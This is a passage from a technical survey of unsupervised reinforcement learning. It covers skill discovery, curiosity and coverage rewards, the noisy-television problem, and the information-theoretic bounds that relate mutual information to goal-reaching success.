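CSF and METRA give the policy the same form of reward, and later work has found problems that affect both. One is that a body can travel far through its possible states without doing anything useful. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) trained METRA on a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions and 359 observed values. The humanoid's arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and at random. The number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of joints, but only a small share resemble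 walking or punching.

Their remedy, RGSD, starts from 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. Before the agent acts, an encoder learns to give each recording its own direction in the code space. The policy then receives DIAYN's reward, which is higher when the encoder maps the current state close to the code. If the code is the direction of a recording, this reward teaches the agent to imitate that recording. Codes between these directions lead to new movements, such as variations on a run or a punch.

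RGSD thus returns to mutual information. The encoder has already learned which differences between movements matter, so the agent can no longer score well just by twitching a joint. Rho and colleagues report that the humanoid imitated all five kinds of movement and found variations on them. In later locomotion tasks, it kept to a requested style better than with methods based on imitation alone. The method requires a good deal of prior knowledge. Someone has to choose and record suitable movements, and training episodes also start from poses in the recordings. It would be hard to apply to a machine whose useful movements nobody has seen.

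### Using symmetry

Prior knowledge can also take the form of a symmetry. On a flat, open floor, walking north and walking east are the same skill turned by 90 degrees, but METRA has to learn each separately. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) builds this symmetry into the agent. If the state and the skill code turn by some angle, the action turns with them, so learning to walk north also teaches the robot to walk east.

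Suppose that rotation leaves the dynamics, the starting states, the distribution of codes and the distance measure unchanged. Then the Wasserstein objective provably has at least one optimal solution in which rotating the state and code together rotates the policy's actions in the same way and leaves the score unchanged. Restricting the search to such policies and scores therefore does not lower the best achievable value of the objective. Any score can be made invariant in this way by averaging it over all joint rotations of state and code.

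Chang and colleagues report that, with both numerical states and images, their agent covered more ground than a strong distance-based method and learned later tasks more efficiently. The designer needs to know the symmetry in advance but doesn't need recordings. The guarantee no longer applies if the floor slopes or a wall blocks one side, because walking north and walking east then have different results.

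### Learning from less data

*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) addresses two other weaknesses. METRA stores each run with the code that produced it and reuses the run for training. But φ keeps changing, so a code that meant "east" when the robot recorded the run may later mean "north". Training more often on the same data then reinforces outdated codes.

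Their method, GenDa, applies hindsight relabelling to skills. It replaces the stored code with the direction in which the run moved on the current map:

$$z_{\text{new}}=\frac{\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)}{\|\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\|}$$

Because the labels now come from φ, the network could give every run the same direction and still match all its labels. GenDa prevents this by penalizing runs whose directions are too similar. The policy trains on a mixture of original and new codes, including codes taken from shorter parts of a run.

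The other weakness is that a skill can depend on where the agent starts. METRA's humanoid always started from the same point in training, and when Park, Oh and colleagues moved that point, the same skill code produced different paths. GenDa therefore gives the policy a filtered state that keeps the information needed for movement and leaves out what φ already represents, mainly the body's location.

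They then froze each method's skills and trained a second policy to choose among them. The table shows how often this policy reached random goals with each body when given numerical states, averaged over four training runs. The "dog" has 38 action dimensions.

| Body and starting point | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, fixed | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| Humanoid, random | 8% | 4% | 68% |
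| Four-legged robot, fixed | 50% | 81% | 78% |
| Four-legged robot, random | 1% | 4% | 35% |
| Dog, fixed | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Dog, random | 0% | 0% | 53% |

CSF and METRA both did badly from random starting points, which suggests that the weakness has little to do with whether φ learns from a Wasserstein or a mutual information objective. The table also shows that a method can cover a lot of ground and still struggle from random starting points, as GenDa did with the four-legged robot when run without the filter.

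GenDa also needed less experience. After 2 million steps, its humanoid reached 73% of goals from the fixed start and 77% from random starts, compared with 83% and 68% after 10 million. Results varied considerably between runs, but the averages support the claim that GenDa can match earlier methods with a fifth of the data on these two tasks. In a maze with longer routes, GenDa reached only 14% of goals after 2 million steps, compared with 41% after 10 million.

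GenDa doesn't need recordings or a known symmetry, but it assumes that a skill should work in much the same way wherever it is used. This assumption is less reasonable where the ground changes from ice to gravel than on an open floor. GenDa also keeps METRA's bias towards long journeys. Park, Oh and colleagues acknowledge that maximising temporal distance encourages large movements and makes it harder to learn the fine ones that precise manipulation requires. Threading a needle, for example, requires control of the millimetre-scale movements that these methods were designed to discourage.

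## What do coverage objectives maximise, and what do they leave out?

A coverage objective, Levine's third candidate, rewards the agent for reaching a wide range of states and needs neither goals nor codes. A robot that knows room A well, for example, gets more reward for going to room D. Researchers measure coverage in four ways, often calling any of them "novelty" or "curiosity": how rarely the agent has visited a state, how badly it predicted the state, how much it learned from the visit, and how evenly it spreads its visits. All four lead to much the same behaviour in a small, predictable world, but to different behaviour once the world contains randomness.

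### Visit counts

The simplest coverage reward is a bonus that shrinks with each visit:

$$r(s)=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

Here N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the current one, and β sets the size of the bonus. If β is 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an average of N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If the robot has been in room A 100 times and in room B four times, the bonus for B is about five times as large, and B stays the better choice until the counts are equal.

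Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that a bonus of this kind, based on counts of state-action pairs, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. Kolter and Ng (2009) showed that a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N cannot guarantee this, because it leads to too little exploration.

Counting works for four rooms, but a camera almost never produces the same image twice, so nearly every image would look new. Bellemare and colleagues therefore infer a count from a *density model*, which assigns a probability to each image. Let ρ be an image's probability before the model trains on it, and ρ′ its probability after the model has trained on it once. If the model had simply counted the image N̂ times in n̂ observations, these would be

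$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'=\frac{\hat N+1}{\hat n+1}$$

Solving for N̂ gives the *pseudo-count*:

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose updating a model on an image once raises the probability it assigns to that image from 2% to 2.97%. The pseudo-count is then about 2. If the probability rises only to 2.1%, the pseudo-count is about 20, because one more example hardly changes the model's estimate. The pseudo-count can be this high even if the agent has never seen that exact image, as long as it has seen similar ones.

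Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-count in the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the true count, though it stayed much smaller. They also added the bonus to the score in Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero in this game. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus learned to get through 15 rooms consistently.

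### Prediction error

Another approach trains a network f to predict the next state and pays the agent for the network's mistakes:

$$r=\left\|f(\phi(s),a)-\phi(s')\right\|^2$$

The function φ turns each image into a shorter vector. Predictions improve with practice, so familiar transitions give less reward. In 2017, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues introduced a version that trains φ as part of a network that predicts which action the agent took between two images. These *inverse-dynamics features* tend to keep information about what the agent can affect and drop the rest, such as leaves moving outside a window.

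In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments. The agents received neither the game score nor a signal that a game had ended. They scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features, and in 70% with features from an untrained, random network. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, rallies eventually grew so long that the emulator malfunctioned. Agents also learned to avoid dying, because a game over sent them back to the start, where they could already predict what would happen.

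These scores may overstate how useful curiosity is elsewhere. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so an agent that looks for surprises also scores points. In some games, though, the curious agent did worse than random play.

A variant removes the need to predict the future. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, pass each observation through a fixed network g with random weights and train a second network ĝ to reproduce the output:

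$$r(s')=\left\|\hat g(s')-g(s')\right\|^2$$

ĝ accurately reproduces the random network's output, which has no useful meaning in itself, only for observations similar to those in its training data. The error therefore roughly measures how unfamiliar an observation is. On Montezuma's Revenge, agents rewarded only with this error consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. Agents that also received the score often found 22.

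### Information gain and disagreement

A large error doesn't mean that the agent has learned anything. *Information gain* measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works:

$$r=D\bigl(p(\theta\mid \text{data},s')\,\|\,p(\theta\mid \text{data})\bigr)$$

where θ stands for the unknown facts, such as the parameters of a model of the environment, and D is the KL divergence. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that a door always opens when pushed or never does. One push settles the question and earns 1 bit, and the next push earns nothing. If the robot already knows that another door opens at random half the time, pushing that door earns nothing at all, even though the robot can never predict the result.

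Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a suitable density model, the information gained about how often states occur is at most 1/N̂, where N̂ is a pseudo-count that stands in for the number of visits N. A bonus equal to this gain therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/N̂, which is too fast for the guarantee that comes with a 1/√N bonus.

Computing information gain exactly is impractical for a large neural network. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, use the disagreement between several models instead. They train five networks to predict the next state, each from a different starting point and on a different random sample of the data. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

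$$r=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left\|f_i(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\right\|^2$$

where f̄ is the average prediction. In unfamiliar places the networks guess differently, and with more data their predictions converge.

Suppose a lamp is on (1) or off (0) with equal chance at every step. A single network trained on squared error learns to predict 0.5, so its squared error stays at 0.25. Five such networks all learn to predict 0.5, so their disagreement falls to zero. The same should happen when an outcome is merely too hard to predict. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, which could keep an agent that seeks prediction errors busy indefinitely.

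The disagreement formula doesn't contain the actual next state, so the agent can compute an action's reward before taking it. This makes the reward convenient for planning.

### State entropy

The fourth quantity belongs to a whole policy. It is the entropy of the policy's state occupancy:

$$H(d^\pi)=-\sum_s d^\pi(s)\log d^\pi(s)$$

A count bonus shrinks as the agent explores, but the entropy of the agent's state visits stays high as long as it keeps visiting states evenly. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) maximises this entropy by solving a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems.

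1. Start with any policy and put it in a collection with weight 1.
2. Estimate the state occupancy d of the whole collection. To run the collection, the agent draws one policy at random according to the weights and follows it for the entire run.
3. Give each state a reward equal to the rate at which entropy would rise if the agent spent slightly more time there. This is −log d(s) − 1, so rare states pay more.
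4. Train a new policy to maximise this reward.
5. Add the new policy with a small weight η, multiply all the old weights by 1 − η, and return to step 2.

Suppose each policy sends the robot to one room for good, the weight η is 0.25, and we ignore the time spent in the hall. If the first policy goes to A, the entropy of the collection is 0. Rooms B, C and D are equally rare, and the next three policies go to one each. The entropy rises to 0.81, 1.42 and then 1.88 bits, out of a possible 2. The robot now goes to A 42% of the time and to B only 14%, so the fifth policy goes to B again. With a weight as large as 0.25, the rooms' shares keep overshooting 25%, and Hazan and colleagues' guarantee requires much smaller weights.

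The algorithm keeps the old policies because the newest one may cover very little. Each policy in this example has an entropy of zero on its own. The agent also can't replace the collection with a single policy that averages their action probabilities, as Hazan and colleagues prove with a world of six states. Suppose a robot turns left or right at two forks in a row. Two left turns lead to the left room, two right turns to the right room, and one of each to the middle room. The first policy turns left at the first fork a third of the time and then always turns left again; after a right turn, it chooses either side with equal chance. The second policy is its mirror image. Both policies reach every room a third of the time, but a policy that averages their action probabilities reaches the middle room only a quarter of the time. Picking one of the two policies at random for each run still reaches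 every room a third of the time, because the occupancy of a collection is the weighted average of its members' occupancies.

The result is therefore a mixture of policies, but a single policy could do equally well. For any mixture, the policy that picks action a in state s with probability d(s, a)/d(s) has the same occupancy. In the four-room example, this policy starts in the hall, chooses a room at random and then stays in that room.

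For smooth objectives, the number of rounds the algorithm needs doesn't depend on the number of states. Entropy isn't smooth, because the reward becomes infinite for a state the agent has never visited. Hazan and colleagues therefore add a small constant to every probability, and the number of rounds in their guarantee then grows with the number of states. The guarantee also assumes that step 4 always finds a nearly optimal policy, which is hard in a large environment. Their experiments are small and compare the method only with random actions. The simulated ant reached more distinct positions as its collection grew, but they measured coverage using only its location and five other numbers instead of its full 29-dimensional state.

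In a continuous space, the agent can estimate entropy from the distances between states, without dividing the space into cells. If the nearest recorded states are far away, the agent has rarely been in that region. A typical reward is the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, so a state whose neighbours are ten times as far away earns about 2.3 more. APT (Active Pre-Training) uses this kind of estimate. The result depends on how the agent measures distance, the problem that METRA's temporal distance was meant to solve.

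### The noisy television

Suppose one of the robot's rooms contains a television, and pressing a button on the remote control brings up a random picture. An agent that earns reward for prediction errors can keep earning it by pressing the button forever, because even a perfect model of the television would make errors.

Burda and colleagues built this trap in their large-scale study. The agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching the furthest room. It never found the goal with this reward alone, but with a bonus for prediction error it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel. Learning became drastically slower with both inverse-dynamics and random features, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently after much longer training. Inverse-dynamics features help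 little here because the agent itself changes the channel, so its action can be inferred from the picture.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and its first proposed solution to Schmidhuber's 1991 work. His solution was to reward decreases in error, an early form of learning progress.

An agent that earns a bonus for rarely visited states can get stuck pressing a button that changes the image on a screen. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) distinguishes a screen that flips between a few preset images from one with an endless supply of new ones. With ten images, the bonus soon fades, because after 1,000 presses the agent has seen each image about 100 times. If every image is new, each count stays at 1 and the bonus doesn't fade. A density model may help by treating all static as alike, but it has to learn to do so. A language-model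 agent that earned a bonus for new web pages could similarly keep reloading a page that shows a new random string at every visit.

Random network distillation has a similar weakness. Burda and colleagues designed it to avoid the noisy television problem, and it removes one cause, because the current image alone determines the correct output. But an image unlike any in the training data can still produce a large error, so the agent can keep watching a television that keeps showing new images.

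Maximising state entropy doesn't stop a robot from watching television if the picture counts as part of the state. Suppose the television in room A shows 1,000 pictures with equal probability, while the other three rooms always look the same. There are then 1,003 distinct states, and a robot that visits them evenly spends 99.7% of its time in front of the television. This incentive doesn't fade, because familiar pictures add as much to the entropy as new ones. The designer can avoid the problem by measuring the entropy of the robot's position alone, but then a person has decided which outcomes matter.

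Information gain resists the television best in principle, because static teaches the agent nothing once it knows that the pictures are random. Disagreement should behave similarly after enough training. In 2025, Hou, An and Du, in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), tested how well these methods hold up, along with their own method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). LPM trains one network to predict the next observation and a second to estimate how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the fall in error, measured on a logarithmic scale:

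$$r=\text{expected log error before the update}-\text{log error now}$$

In one test by Hou and colleagues, the agent drove a car in a valley. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells, and the table shows the share of cells each method reached, averaged over five runs. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. EDT rewards distance from the most similar state in the agent's memory of the current episode.

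| Method | What it rewards | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | Prediction error | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | Error in copying a random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| EDT | Distance from remembered states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Ensemble | Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| LPM | Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The collapse of prediction error is clear. LPM's lead over disagreement when noise is present is less certain, because LPM's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points. Disagreement also did much better without noise. In a separate three-dimensional maze with 2,176 positions, LPM visited about 1,348 on average across one version without noise and two with it, compared with 1,252 for the next-best method.

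Hou and colleagues call their reward a monotone indicator of information gain. However, they prove only that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and that, under their theorem's assumptions, one is zero exactly when the other is. The reward could therefore be large even when the gain is small.

### Does coverage leave usable control?

An agent can cover its environment without controlling it. Suppose the hall contains a lift that takes the robot to one of the four rooms at random. If the robot takes the lift at the start of every run, it reaches all four rooms equally often and the entropy of its final room is 2 bits, the maximum for four rooms, but it cannot go to room D on request.

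This supports Levine's distinction between collecting data and using it. Skew-Fit (Pong et al.) makes the more specific criticism that policies rewarded for novelty visit new states but quickly forget them as other states become more novel. It adds that a policy trained only to maximise state entropy can do nothing else, because there is no way to tell it to reach a particular state.

Agents trained with random network distillation provide some evidence for this. On Montezuma's Revenge, the pure explorers got their best scores when they interacted with objects such as keys. Once these interactions became repetitive, the agents had no incentive to continue, so their scores weren't consistently high. Adding a novelty bonus to a goal-reaching reward doesn't necessarily help either. When Pong and colleagues tried this with a simulated ant in a labyrinth, the bonus overwhelmed the reward for reaching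 goals.

Some exploring agents do keep what they learn. Hazan and colleagues' algorithm keeps every policy it trains, and in the four-room example one of them goes straight to D. A user could find that policy by checking where each one leads. But if the designer replaces the mixture with a single policy of equal entropy, the robot chooses a room at random, and the user can no longer pick out a policy that goes straight to D. Curious agents also keep some general skill. In the large-scale study, an agent that had explored the first level of Super Mario Bros. explored the second more effectively than one that started from scratch. Transfer was weaker to a level with a night-time colour scheme, and both tests measured further exploration rather than success at a requested task.

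The stronger reply is that the useful result of exploration can be a learned model rather than the policy. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that learns a model of its environment and a policy for exploring it. Several small networks predict the features of the next image, and the exploration policy earns reward where they disagree. The policy trains inside the learned model, so the agent can estimate which states will be informative before reaching them, and seek those out. As new data arrives, the predictions converge and the policy moves on to other states, but the model keeps what it has learned. When someone later supplies a reward, the agent can train a new policy inside the model.

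Hazan and colleagues analyse an agent that can list every state. The agent records where each action led and reuses these records in every round, even though the reward changes each time. Once it has tried every action often enough in every state it can reach, it can plan for any reward that depends on the state. Go-Explore instead keeps an archive of the states it has found and ways of getting back to them.

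The criticism therefore applies to the exploration policy but not to the whole agent. LEXA separates the two by training an explorer and an achiever. The achiever learns to reach goals, but it can only learn from the data the explorer collected. If the explorer spent most of its time changing TV channels, the data will contain many images of static and few examples of how to open a door.

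## How are the three kinds of objective related?

Skew-Fit maximises the mutual information between the goal and the final state. Pong and colleagues write this quantity in two ways, and between them the two versions contain the main ingredients of all three kinds of objective:

$$H(S)-H(S\mid G)=I(S;G)=H(G)-H(G\mid S)$$

Here S is the outcome and G is the goal.

- H(S) measures how varied the outcomes are, which is coverage.
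- H(S | G) measures how unpredictable the outcome remains for somebody who knows the goal.
- H(G) measures how varied the goals are.
- H(G | S) measures how unsure an observer remains about the goal after seeing the outcome. It is zero for an agent that always reaches its goal.

For example, a robot might have the same five actions in every state. Four of them always lead to rooms A, B, C and D, respectively. The fifth leads to a screen that shows one of four images at random, so there are eight possible outcomes. A user asks for each outcome equally often. The robot goes to the room the user names, or to the screen if the user names an image. It always reaches the requested room but gets the requested image only a quarter of the time, so it succeeds in (4 × 1 + 4 × 1/4) / 8 = 62.5% of attempts.

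All eight outcomes are equally likely, so H(S) is 3 bits. A room goal leaves no uncertainty about the outcome and an image goal leaves 2 bits, so H(S | G) averages 1 bit and the mutual information is 2 bits. H(G) − H(G | S) is also 2 bits, since H(G) is 3 bits and H(G | S) averages 1 bit. A room outcome identifies the goal, but an image outcome could have come from any of four goals.

A low H(G | S) does not guarantee success. Suppose the robot goes to B when the user asks for A, goes to A when the user asks for B, and also swaps C and D. An observer who knows about the swaps can still work out the goal, so the mutual information is still 2 bits. But the robot now succeeds only 12.5% of the time, no better than if it ignored the goal.

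### Which terms each objective includes

Ordinary goal-reaching methods lower H(G | S) and take the goals as given. Warde-Farley and colleagues derive DISCERN's objective by starting from the full mutual information and dropping H(G), because it does not depend on the parameters of the policy or of the network that guesses the goal. Over time the policy does affect H(G), since DISCERN draws its goals from states the agent has visited, but the agent gets no reward for making those goals more varied. Skew-Fit restores the H(G) term by favouring rare states as goals.

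Skill learning replaces the goal G with a code Z. DIAYN fixes H(Z) at its maximum, so its agent only has to lower H(Z | S), while DADS maximizes H(S) − H(S | Z).

A state-entropy agent maximises H(S) alone. Once its model is accurate, an agent that seeks prediction errors maximises the randomness in the outcomes, which mutual information subtracts.

### Four agents in the same world

Let p be the probability that the robot chooses the screen, and let it divide the rest of its choices equally among the four rooms. Write h(p) for the *binary entropy*, the uncertainty about an event with probability p:

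$$h(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

The entropy of the outcome is h(p) + 2 bits, because there are four equally likely rooms and four equally likely images. The screen contributes 2p bits of noise, meaning uncertainty that remains even for somebody who knows which action the robot took. The difference is the information that the outcome carries about the action:

$$I=h(p)+2-2p$$

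This is largest when log₂((1 − p)/p) = 2, so 1 − p = 4p and p = 1/5. An agent with five equally likely codes can achieve this maximum by giving each action its own code. The outcome then carries log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

| What the agent maximises | Chooses the screen | Entropy of outcomes | Noise | Information about the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on eight equally likely goals | 50% | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
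| Mutual information | 20% | 2.72 bits | 0.40 bits | 2.32 bits |
| State entropy | 50% | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Raw prediction error | 100% | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The goal-reaching agent spends half its time at the screen because half of its goals are images. The mutual-information agent treats the screen as a single option because it cannot choose among the images. The entropy agent counts each image as a separate state worth visiting, so it chooses the screen as often as the goal-reaching agent does. But the entropy agent's 2 bits describe its own random choice of action, which a user cannot influence. The prediction-error agent stays at the screen permanently, like the agents in front of the noisy television.

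### Goal reaching as a fixed guess

Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that goal reaching is a special case of the variational bound used in skill learning. With a goal g in place of the code, the bound is

$$I(S;G)\;\ge\;H(G)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(g\mid s)\right]$$

where q(g | s) is the guess of an observer, the role that DIAYN's discriminator plays. Choi and colleagues consider what happens if the designer fixes this observer in advance instead of training it. Let it always assume that the goal was somewhere near the outcome, following a normal distribution centred on s with a fixed width σ. Then

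$$\log q(g\mid s)=-\frac{\|g-s\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

A policy that maximises this bound minimises the squared distance to the goal, which is a standard goal-reaching objective. This result holds when goals and states belong to the same space and both σ and the distribution of goals stay fixed.

In the eight-outcome world, the equivalent observer bets that the outcome it sees was the goal. Suppose it gives this a probability of 62.5% and splits the rest equally among the other seven goals. The reward then has one value for success and another for failure, so it is the ordinary indicator reward on a different scale. The bound is

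$$3+0.625\log_2 0.625+0.375\log_2\frac{0.375}{7}\approx 0.99\text{ bits}$$

which is only half of the true 2 bits. An observer that learned from experience would notice that an image could mean any of the four image goals, and its bound would reach 2 bits.

Choi and colleagues accept that a fixed guess generally gives a very loose bound, but it makes training stable because the reward never changes. It also prevents the mix-up between rooms. If the robot went to B when the user asked for A, a trained observer would learn that pattern and reward it. The fixed observer keeps penalising the robot until it goes to the right room.

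An observer can also be partly fixed and partly trained. In one experiment, the observer learned only a separate width for each coordinate. A simulated point could move in two directions, one of which was disturbed by a strong random force. The learned widths were 0.368 in the calm direction and 1.648 in the disturbed one, so under the formula above, an error of the same size is penalized about 20 times as heavily in the calm direction. In a ten-dimensional version, the agent learned to reach goals in the calmest direction faster than with equal, fixed widths. Learned widths are useful if the user doesn't care about the directions that are hard to control. If the user does care, they are a drawback, because the agent has less incentive to improve its limited control over those directions.

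The connection also means that skill learning can use hindsight relabelling. After a run, Choi and colleagues replace the original code with one drawn from the discriminator's prediction of which code led to the final state. They tested this with DIAYN on a simulated humanoid with 1,000 codes. After 10 million steps, the discriminator identified the right code 76% of the time, compared with 10% without relabelling.

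They also tested whether the humanoid could reproduce the velocity of a given target state. The discriminator mapped the target to a code, and the agent ran the corresponding skill. With 10 or 20 codes, relabelling made the skills easier to recognise and brought the velocity closer to the target. With 1,000 codes, it made the skills much easier to recognise but raised the squared velocity error from 0.33 to 1.57. Raising the mutual information bound therefore did not reliably make the agent better at reaching states chosen for it.

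### Goal sensitivity

The fixed-guess argument relates the two training objectives, but it doesn't say how much success to expect from an agent with a given amount of mutual information. Modirshanechi and colleagues address this with a measure they call *goal sensitivity*. It is the average advantage of pursuing the goal that counts over pursuing one chosen at random:

$$C=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{g,g'}\bigl[J(g\mid g)-J(g\mid g')\bigr]$$

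N is the number of states, each of which is also a possible goal, and J(g | g′) is the agent's score on goal g while it pursues g′. The robot in the example scores 0.625 when it pursues the right goal and 0.125 on average when it pursues a random one, so its goal sensitivity is 0.5. A robot that ignored the goal would have a sensitivity of 0.

Theorem 5.1 in the paper relates sensitivity to average performance J. For persistent goals and exact timing,

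$$J=C+\frac{1}{N}$$

The agent can be in only one state at a time, so whatever it pursues, its scores across all N goals add up to 1. Its average score when pursuing an unrelated goal is therefore always 1/N, which makes maximising sensitivity the same as maximising performance.

This doesn't hold for an opportunity window, because the robot can pass through several goals before the window closes. Suppose there are four states, a start, a trap, X and Y, and the window lasts two steps without discounting late arrivals. The robot can reach Y with certainty by going through X, or jump straight to Y with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting permanently stuck in the trap. Going through X is more reliable, but it also reaches goal X, which makes the robot's behaviour less specific to Y. Pursuing Y contributes 1/4 − 2/16 = 0.125 to the sensitivity if the robot goes through X, and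 0.9/4 − 1/16 = 0.1625 if it jumps, so maximising sensitivity would make it choose the less reliable route.

For windows, the theorem guarantees only that J is at least C × N/(N − 1). A policy with the greatest possible sensitivity, C\*, therefore falls short of the best performance by at most 1 − C\* × N/(N − 1). This bound is useful when the agent can control nearly everything but weak otherwise. In the five-action world with a one-step window, the bound is 0.43, but the actual shortfall is zero.

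Goal sensitivity is also closely related to empowerment. In a deterministic world, empowerment over K steps equals log(1 + N C\*), where C\* is the greatest possible sensitivity for exact timing at step K. With only the four rooms, C\* is 3/4, so the formula gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The formula also happens to give the right answer with the random screen, log₂(1 + 8 × 0.5) = log₂ 5, although the theorem doesn't cover this case.

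### How much information success implies

Theorem 6.1 treats the goal as a message and the outcome as what an observer receives. Let x be the success rate, which equals C + 1/N for persistent goals and exact timing. For any policy,

$$I(G;S)\;\ge\;\log_2 N-h(x)-(1-x)\log_2(N-1)$$

This follows from *Fano's inequality*, which limits how uncertain an observer can be if a guess is right with probability x. Here, the guess is that the outcome was the goal. In the five-action world with exact timing at the next step, x = 0.625 and the bound is 0.99 bits, the same as for the fixed observer.

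The upper bound requires the policy to be *consistent*, meaning that pursuing a goal gives at least as good a chance of reaching it as pursuing any other. If x is at least one half, the bound in bits is

$$I(G;S)\;\le\;\log_2 N-2(1-x)$$

With x = 0.625 this gives 2.25 bits. The true value, 2 bits, lies between the two bounds. The bounds coincide at both extremes, at 0 bits for a success rate of 12.5% and 3 bits for a success rate of 100%.

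The upper bound can fail if the robot does not meet the requirement of consistency. Suppose the robot stops trying to show two of the four images, going to room A when the user requests one and to room B when the user requests the other. It now chooses A, B and the screen a quarter of the time each, and C and D an eighth of the time each. The mutual information rises to 2.25 bits because the robot spends less time at the noisy screen, but its success rate falls to 56.25%. The upper bound at that success rate would be 2.125 bits, but it does not apply because the robot would be more likely to show either abandoned image if it acted as though the user had requested one of the other images.

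For consistent policies, the bounds also give a range for the success rate from information alone. If the outcome carries 2 bits of information about eight equally likely goals, the success rate must be between 50% and about 86%. This range is informative but too wide to replace a direct test of goal reaching.

### Matching skills to later goals

The outcome that training should make distinguishable depends on the goal-reaching task that comes later. Modirshanechi and colleagues match them as follows:

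| Later task | Outcome that should identify the skill | Closest method described earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | The state at a random future step, with later steps less likely | DIAYN, which uses every visited state |
| Exact timing | The state at step K | VIC, which uses the final state |
| Opportunity window | How soon the agent first visits each state | VALOR, which uses the trajectory |

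The match for windows is the weakest. The outcome is a list F with one entry per state. The entry for state g is $\gamma^{T_g-1}$ if the agent first reaches g at step $T_g$ within the window, and 0 otherwise. The theorem guarantees that this list carries at least 2C² nats of information about the goal. With a one-step window in the five-action world, this lower bound is 0.5 nats (0.72 bits), while the true value is 2 bits. An upper bound requires three additional assumptions. Modirshanechi and colleagues leave open which skill-learning objective suits windows best. VALOR's trajectory contains everything in the list but also many details that don't affect the score.

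An objective that doesn't match the task can leave an agent with skills that are useless for it. Suppose the robot has four skills that take it to A, B, C and D on the first step, but all take it to A on the second. The trajectory identifies the skill perfectly, so an objective based on trajectories reaches its maximum of 2 bits. These skills work for a user who needs the robot to visit B within two steps, but not for one who needs it to be in B at exactly step 2. For that second task, the robot's goal sensitivity is zero. An objective based on the final state would have ruled out these skills. Training on trajectories might still produce skills with different endpoints, but the objective doesn't specifically favor them. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often such mismatches arise in trained agents.

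Even with the right match, the user has to choose a skill for each goal. Skill learning usually makes all skills equally likely in training, but the user may select some much more often than others. Proposition 6.1 uses the *total variation distance* δ between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the differences in probability. It shows that the mutual information in training and in later use differs by at most

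$$h(\delta)+\delta\log_2\bigl(M^2(M-1)\bigr)$$

where M is the number of possible outcomes and is at least as large as the number of skills.

If training gives the robot in the five-action world one skill per action, all four image goals require the screen skill. A user with eight equally likely goals then selects that skill half the time, instead of a fifth of the time as in training, so δ is 0.3. The information falls from 2.32 bits in training to 2 bits in use, a difference of 0.32 bits. The proposition allows a difference of up to 3.52 bits, which is more than all the information the skills can carry, so it guarantees nothing here. It is more useful when δ is small. At δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.17 bits.

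Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest using δ as a diagnostic. A large δ can mean that training produced many distinct skills that the user rarely needs. This is a reason to be cautious about measuring progress by the number of skills an agent has learned.

### When the results apply

These theorems assume finite numbers of states, actions and skills. They also assume that each goal is a complete state, that all goals and all training skills are equally likely, and that the user always selects the same skill for the same goal.

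Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If some goals are more common than others, the equation J = C + 1/N becomes a range, from C plus the probability of the rarest goal to C plus the probability of the most common one. The upper bound on information then requires a stricter form of consistency. For example, if the user requests A ten times as often as B, the robot must be at least ten times as likely to reach B when it pursues B as when it pursues A. When goals are equally likely, the user can always obtain a consistent policy by choosing, for each goal, the skill most likely to reach it from the current state, but there is no such guarantee for the stricter form.

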